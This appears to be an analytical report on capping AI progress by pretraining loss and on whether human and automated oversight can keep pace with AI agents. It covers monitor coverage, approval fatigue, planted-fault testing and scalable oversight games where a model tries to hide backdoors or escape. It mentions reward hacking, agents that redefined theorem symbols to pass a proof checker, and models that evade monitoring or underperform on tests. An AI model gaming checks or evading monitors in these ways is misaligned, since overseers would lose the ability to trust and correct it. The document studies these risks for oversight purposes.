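Kaplan also worries that if a cap stops labs from improving their base models, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that AI behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A base model learns to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards results, so a flawed check of those results can teach the model reward hacking. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

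A cap could also let progress build up for later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that labs could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes a similar point and prefers caps on computing power or a required delay before deployment. But a cap on training computation also limits an input rather than capability itself. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, found that two teams with the same training budget can end up with very different capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, many of them far less. A cap at that level would not have restricted most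 of them.

Kaplan wants to keep using loss but also track three other measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third is most closely tied to his stated aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He offers to share data with OpenAI, and Anthropic will keep working with outside evaluators who audit such efforts. According to oaoage, he also calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial and says there is no solid science of alignment yet.

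His alternatives have weaknesses too. Capability indices depend on benchmarks, and Lorica observes that many benchmarks have become obsolete while loss has held up well. A lab could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. Using both measures would make cheating harder, because if a lab inflated its model's loss, the model would score surprisingly well on the tests for that loss. But such scores wouldn't prove cheating, since OpenAI's o3 also scored surprisingly well for its loss without any manipulation.

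### Did progress speed up sevenfold?

The published losses also started an argument about how fast loss is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

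A lab at 0.76 would reach a cap of 0.70 in about five months if the new rate continues, but in 2.7 years at the old rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep line is a backlog clearing. The longer average would then be a better guide: from GPT-4 in early 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, which would put 0.70 about a year and a half further on.

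Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. It goes back to Claude 1 in 2023 and, as 机器之心 reports, includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which shows a large drop in loss. METR wrote in an update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that difference but would not explain why Anthropic sped up, so some of the acceleration may be real. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

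Capability indices show no matching break. METR researchers suggested a reason in a December 5 note, which had less review than METR's usual reports. Besides loss, models differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as when they reason at length before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves, and the shares of OpenAI's progress that came from lower loss and from better use of tokens have changed over time. This would fit the record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which loss hardly changed but the models became far more capable. The loss curve alone would have suggested almost no progress in those years and rapid progress in 2026, while a capability index would have shown fairly steady progress throughout.

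### Half speed at fixed perplexity

If a cap held loss still, how fast would models go on improving? Ivanov estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model in a way that doesn't depend on how it cuts text into tokens, using texts newer than any of the models' training data. He then fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss and the release date:

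score = a + b × loss + c × date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models over the period, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If five points double the time horizon, the horizon of a lab that never improved its base model would still grow about 2.6-fold a year, compared with 6.3-fold at the open-weight frontier.

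Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading labs' closed models, which he stresses it may not. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Labs under a cap would move people and computers into reinforcement learning, which might speed up the half of progress that comes from it. But developers of open models can train on the answers of stronger closed ones, so some of their gains may depend on closed models and would shrink if those slowed down as well. The formula is also based on only 19 models, so it supports few conclusions about any single lab.

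Ivanov's data does weaken another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's measure overrates recent models because labs now train them on more code. He got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts.

### What a limit on loss leaves out

As a measure of a civilization's intelligence, loss leaves out nearly all of the civilization, because it describes only one ingredient of one lab's models. Two labs whose base models had a loss of 0.70 would score the same even if one ran a thousand copies and the other ran ten million, or if only one gave its copies access to laboratories and bank accounts. The number also would not change if every scientist in the world began using the model. Even so, a flawed limit that labs follow could do more good than a perfect one they ignore, and halving the pace of model improvement might be very beneficial.

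Pachocki's proposal addresses oversight through the milestone, which is separate from the number. He expects monitoring to get harder as loss falls, but he gives no rule for how much harder, and models with equal loss can also differ in how hard they are to monitor. o3 is more capable than GPT-4o but in one way easier to check, because it writes out reasoning that a monitor can read before it answers, while GPT-4o usually answers at once. Someone therefore has to measure oversight directly, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* began to do for the company's own agents. Otherwise a lab could hold its loss at 0.72 for a year and stay within the limit while running ten times as many agents with the same number of people checking them.

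## Comparing AI activity with the capacity to oversee it

If a lab runs ten times as many agents, its staff have about ten times as much to check, whatever the models' loss or score on a capability index. Whether they can keep up depends on how much the agents produce, how long each item takes to check and how many people are available to check it.

### The parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity, the amount of AI activity that people and their tools can oversee, has five parts, which one can measure separately:

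| Part | How to measure it | Earlier measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume to be checked | items per day | AI labor, tokens written, agents' running hours |
| Time per check | minutes of a competent person's time | time horizon, since longer tasks tend to leave more to read |
| Difficulty of checking against producing | time to check divided by time to produce | records of solved problems, which favour easily checked fields |
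| Speed of response | time from an action to its correction | operations and tokens per second |
| Reliability of AI assistants that help to check | share of planted faults they catch | capability indices, correlation between judges' errors |

The earlier measures are only indirect evidence. The amount of AI labor, for example, limits how much AI systems can produce but doesn't measure how much of that output needs checking. Economic output bears on none of the five parts, because GDP measures what people pay for work, not whether anyone has checked it.

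AI systems already write more text than people can read. Epoch AI cites an estimate of roughly 560 million tokens per second. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 5 tokens per second, so it would take 420 million people, reading six hours a day, to read everything once. After another year of tenfold growth, it would take 4.2 billion, more than the number of people with jobs. However, most of this text goes to someone who asked for it, and much of it needs no further check.

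The difficulty of checking varies more than any other part. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and two minutes to check. Checking a translation from an unfamiliar language takes as long as learning the language or finding someone who speaks it. Checking a forecast requires waiting for the event.

### Forty thousand changes a day

Suppose a company's agents make 40,000 changes to its software each day. Each change needs 15 minutes of review, so the company needs 10,000 hours of reviewing. It has 1,000 reviewers who can each review for 6 hours, which gives 6,000 hours. In general,

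share fully checked = (reviewers × hours each) / (changes × time per check)

up to a maximum of 100 percent. Here the share is 60 percent. The reviewers can either check 24,000 changes fully or give all 40,000 changes 9 minutes each.

Whether it is better to review 60 percent of the changes fully or spend nine minutes on every change depends on how many faults reviewers miss by hurrying. If a full review finds 90 percent of the faults in a change, fully reviewing 60 percent of the changes finds 54 percent of all faults. Nine-minute reviews are better only if they find more than 54 percent. Reviewers who can tell which changes are risky could do better than either by spending their time on those.

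If the company holds back every change until somebody has checked it, the queue grows by 16,000 a day. After five days, clearing it would take all the reviewers more than three days, even if the agents stopped. If the company releases the changes anyway, it has no queue, but nobody has checked 40 percent of what it is running. Holding changes back is much safer, although the queue is more visible and annoying.

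A more capable model can make the load heavier or lighter:

| Change in the agents' work | Hours needed | Share fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 60% |
| Twice as many changes | 20,000 | 30% |
| Larger changes that take 25 minutes each | 16,667 | 36% |
| Clearer changes, with tests, that take 6 minutes each | 4,000 | 100% |

A better model also makes fewer mistakes, but this may not reduce the number that get through review. If 2 percent of the 40,000 changes are faulty, there are 800 faults a day, of which the reviewers catch 432 and miss 368. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per change, and the company uses it to make ten times as many changes. There are still 800 faults a day, but the reviewers can now check only 6 percent of the changes, so they catch 43 faults and miss 757, about twice as many as before.

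### Anthropic's count of its own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of this kind, including three on oversight: coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through an automated monitor), review latency (how long a review takes), and escalation rate (how often the system blocks an action). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company measures oversight because agents now hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents. The risk is that AI moves from collaborating with people to leading the work, for instance by deciding the direction of research.

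According to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone. Monitoring coverage was 100 percent, the monitors blocked 0.002 percent of decisions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. In *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, 杨 reports over a billion decisions that month, with about one in 47,000 blocked.

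By these figures, a person reviewed roughly one decision in 4.5 million. People could not have done the monitors' work, because at 10 seconds per decision, a billion decisions would take about 22,000 full-time reviewers. The reliability of the AI monitors therefore matters far more than the number of reviewers, and none of the published figures measures it.

As 杨 points out, the share of blocked decisions is not an error rate. At the published share, about 21,000 of a billion decisions would be blocked. The monitors may have caught nearly everything if the agents tried something harmful 21,000 times, but a tenth at best if they tried 200,000 times, and the published figure would be the same. To distinguish these cases, outsiders would need to know how many planted misbehaviours the monitors catch. 박정환's summary lists both this information and independent attacks on the system as requirements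 for outside checking. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams have.

A coverage figure can also mislead if its list of systems is incomplete. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting kept a filter for biological dangers from running on 133 million conversations that Anthropic collected from contractors. A coverage figure that left out these conversations would still have looked perfect during those months. When Anthropic later scanned the conversations, it found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

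Outside checking is slow as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date, in a year when AI labs released new models every few weeks. METR's task is also getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

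### People who approve almost everything

A common safeguard is to have a person approve each action before an AI agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires a user's approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of these approval requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

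A high approval rate could mean only that the agent rarely asks for anything dangerous, so a later trial counted how many dangerous commands its 1,053 paid testers stopped. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports that human review caught 13.6 percent of them, while an automated check caught 89 percent. Testers may take less care than people protecting their own files, but the gap is very large.

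If the human and automated checks make independent mistakes, using both would catch 90.5 percent, so the human adds only 1.5 percentage points. A second automated check that also catches 89 percent would add much more if its mistakes were independent of the first's, because the two together would miss only 1.2 percent. If it is a copy that misses the same commands, the two together would still miss 11 percent. AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

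People can oversee an agent without approving every step. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users approve individual actions and interrupt the agent in about 5 percent of turns, while experienced users let it run and interrupt in about 9 percent. Anthropic's researchers infer that requiring approval of every action may add friction without adding safety, and that it matters more whether people can notice trouble and step in. This is sensible, but the percentages don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or which users prevented more harm.

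People are also supposed to keep the decisions that need judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested this with 50 professional analysts, who did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one, and the analysts went with that choice 86 percent of the time. If there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. The analysts' choices were reasonable, but a company would be wrong to treat their reports as 50 independent expert opinions, because the reports would mostly reflect the agent's opinion.

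### Backlogs in software and security

In August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, counting only the agents that employees directed themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their working week. If the volume doubled, reading would take the whole week, leaving no time to test or correct anything. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which the study calls "meta-work".

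The agents spend much of their time idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents may even be a good sign for oversight, since an agent waiting for an answer isn't doing anything that somebody will have to undo. It would be worrying if a company's agents stopped waiting because people had begun to answer them without reading.

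Code review is under the same pressure. Tencent's technology news desk, in a Chinese report on the Anthropic study, says that code changes per engineer grew fivefold in six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* adds that human code review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic has an AI reviewer to help, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. If each change were as risky as before, a fivefold increase in changes would bring five times as many such bugs, or about 3.3 times as many with the AI reviewer.

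In security, the backlog first came from bad reports. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He wrote in 2025 that only about 5 percent of that year's security reports described real flaws, and that many of the rest were AI-written nonsense. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, so the team spent 30 person-hours or more for every real flaw. In January 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports.

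Better models have since shifted the work from refuting false reports to fixing real flaws. Somebody has to write, test and distribute a fix for each of the nearly one thousand flaws that AI found in the core of Linux. If each fix takes a maintainer one working day, a thousand fixes take about four and a half years of one person's work. AI can write many of the fixes, but people then have to review them.

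### Weaker judges and stronger models

Most plans for overseeing very capable AI rely on scalable oversight, methods that let a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervise a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works as both sides become more capable. It treated oversight as a game between language models playing a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it.

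Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. As in chess, the gap between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's rating predicts how often the Guard wins.

Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's general Elo rating, which comes from users' votes on chatbots' answers. They expected three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its skill at the game rises linearly with general ability. At the top, extra ability stops helping, just as it wouldn't help a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Results from a simple counting game fit this pattern fairly well.

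| Game | What the Guard has to do | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI's escape in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

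The slopes show whether progress helps the overseer. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, and a new generation of models adds 400 points to the general ability of both. If each general point adds one point to the Houdini's rating but only half a point to the Guard's, the Guard falls 200 points behind and its chance of winning drops from 50 to 24 percent. If the slopes are reversed, the Guard's chance rises to 76 percent. Both sides gain the same general ability in either case, so a general score can't predict whether oversight will get easier or harder.

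The success rates in the table assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which each model that passes inspection becomes the Guard for a slightly stronger one. The chain fails if any step fails. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point head start at equal ability, both slopes are 1, and the model to be overseen is 400 points stronger. Checking that model directly succeeds 50 percent of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76 percent of the time, so the chain succeeds 58 percent of the time. With four steps, the rate falls to 52 percent because there are more chances to fail. Without the head start, checking the model directly succeeds only 9 percent of the time, and extra steps lower the rate further.

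These games are poor models of real oversight in some ways, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden behaviour in their programs is often obvious to a person. Stronger Houdinis were better at writing programs that still worked, but not at disguising the behaviour. In the debates, the two sides argue honestly against each other, whereas real systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The models are also old now, and Engels and colleagues expect success rates to fall further for stronger ones. Still, with a gap of 400 points, the overseer had roughly even odds of success in one game and about 1 in 10 in two others, so whether AI is too capable to oversee depends on the task.

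### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how oversight can keep pace with far more capable systems. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent years checking it and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a formal language so that a simple program, rather than referees, could check every step. They finished in 2014.

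The rewriting took more than a decade because people had to do it. AI systems now write such proofs, including several of the 2026 results in mathematics and computer science. This shifts the work of verification from the checker to the producer. Suppose a formal proof has 50,000 lines, 200 of which state the theorem and the definitions it depends on. At a minute per line, a mathematician would need about 833 hours to read the whole proof. With a proof checker, the mathematician reads only the 200 lines, which takes about 17 hours at perhaps five minutes each. If the next proof is ten times as long, reading its theorem and definitions may still take 17 hours.

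Those 17 hours are essential. The checker accepted the proofs from the Google DeepMind agents that redefined the symbols in their theorems, and only a person would have questioned the new definitions. Similarly, a program proved free of memory errors may still do the wrong thing if its owner forgot to specify what it should do.

Other fields have partial equivalents. A benchmark called CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can rerun a published paper's code on the original data and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. This check used to be rare because few human reviewers had time to rerun a paper's calculations, but it has become easy. It still can't reveal whether somebody collected the data badly.

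### Verification as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that such cheap checks won't be enough. They describe two costs, the cost to automate a task and the cost to verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive the first down exponentially. Human time and experience limit how far the second can fall. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap, and they expect it to widen. The two costs divide work into four kinds:

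| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | safe industrial zone | runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | human artisan zone | pure tacit zone |

The dangerous zone is runaway risk, where a company gains from using agents even if nobody checks them, because it keeps the profit while much of the harm falls on others. Economists call such harm an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. Output rises, but a growing share of it only looks right. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a hollow economy.

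They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI is taking over those simpler versions. Experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for their own replacements. Some early evidence suggests that beginners' jobs are being lost. According to the Tencent report, junior positions at Anthropic fell from 27 percent of technical hiring in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. Anthropic tripled in size over the past year and is an unusual employer, so this may not happen elsewhere.

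The best reply to Catalini and colleagues is that the effort verification takes depends on how people organize the work, rather than being fixed by biology. It has fallen a lot wherever somebody had a reason to reduce it. Checking the Kepler proof once took referees years and is now automatic. An agent that splits its work into small changes with tests can cut review time from 15 minutes to 6. Since unverified work is worth less to buyers, companies have a reason to pay for such improvements. Catalini and colleagues partly agree, because their remedies include better monitoring tools, simulated practice for beginners and laws that make companies liable for harm. However, they warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Their model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how wide the gap is now, so it supports claims about the gap's direction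 more than its timing.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on power and control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this framing of the problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, which people can and should stay in control of. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent because it confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change things in the world. People have that power mostly because of their tools and institutions. For example, a crude program with the password to a bank's payment system can empty an account that a brilliant model without access can't.

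If they're right, it is more useful to measure how much people permit AI systems to do than how smart the systems are. Permissions also affect how much work reviewers have. If 30,000 of the 40,000 daily changes affect only a test copy of the software, where a mistake harms nobody, the reviewers have 10,000 left to check. That takes 2,500 hours, which is less time than they have. A summary of the essay lists other forms of control that don't require a person to check each action, including audits, fail-safes, formal verification and giving a system only the access it needs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers that work at machine speed to halt trading when prices move too fast.

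Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for purposes such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Failures make institutions cautious. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis. It had done well in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

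In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan also expects most future tasks to involve specifying what AI should do and controlling it. The meta-work at Anthropic fits that prediction well, although Narayanan and Kapoor expected the change to take decades.

One objection is that people may keep control in name only. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a commenter on the EA Forum cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives could still overrule it, just as the 50 analysts could have overruled Claude. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls it "deeply wrong" to suppose that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, and thinks Narayanan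 and Kapoor conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it is a normal technology.

Caution in hospitals also does little to slow AI companies' own use of AI. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude leads, with people giving general instructions and supervising, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the share done with full autonomy was still zero, so people chose how much autonomy to allow. On the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, Kapoor says that even capable systems gain real power only after people and institutions choose to give it to them.

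Much of the dispute depends on whether people will refrain from using work they can't check. In medicine, regulators and liability make restraint likely, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits well. In software and AI research, where competition is intense and nobody outside has to approve anything, Catalini and colleagues' account fits the record of 2026 better. Neither outcome depends on whether AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence. Ten reviewers may easily keep up with one brilliant theorem prover but be overwhelmed by a thousand mediocre agents with wide permissions.

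### Signs that oversight is falling behind

Since oversight depends on the task, so do the signs of trouble:

| Field | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Software | Reviewers spend less time on each change as the number of changes rises, but reject no fewer planted faults only because nobody plants any |
| Security | Confirmed flaws wait longer for a fix each month |
| AI research | A lab releases its next model before outside evaluators have finished with the last one |
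| Mathematics | Libraries accept proofs of theorems whose definitions no mathematician has read |
| Medicine | Doctors dismiss most of an AI system's alerts, or accept most of its advice, within seconds |
| Management | Staff choose what the AI recommends even when a test makes it recommend at random |

Some signs of how well oversight is keeping up are ambiguous. A review queue may be long because people are still checking properly, or empty because they have stopped. A low rate of blocked actions may reflect well-behaved agents or poor monitors. An approval rate of 97 percent is fine if 97 percent of the requests are harmless and the reviewers stop the rest.

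Planted faults remove most of this ambiguity, because the organization knows how many it planted. They need to resemble real faults, and someone has to remove the ones that reviewers miss. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent, an organization would need about 200 planted faults before the fall and 200 after. Reviewing 200 faults at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, which is less than 1 percent of one day's work for the company with 1,000 reviewers.
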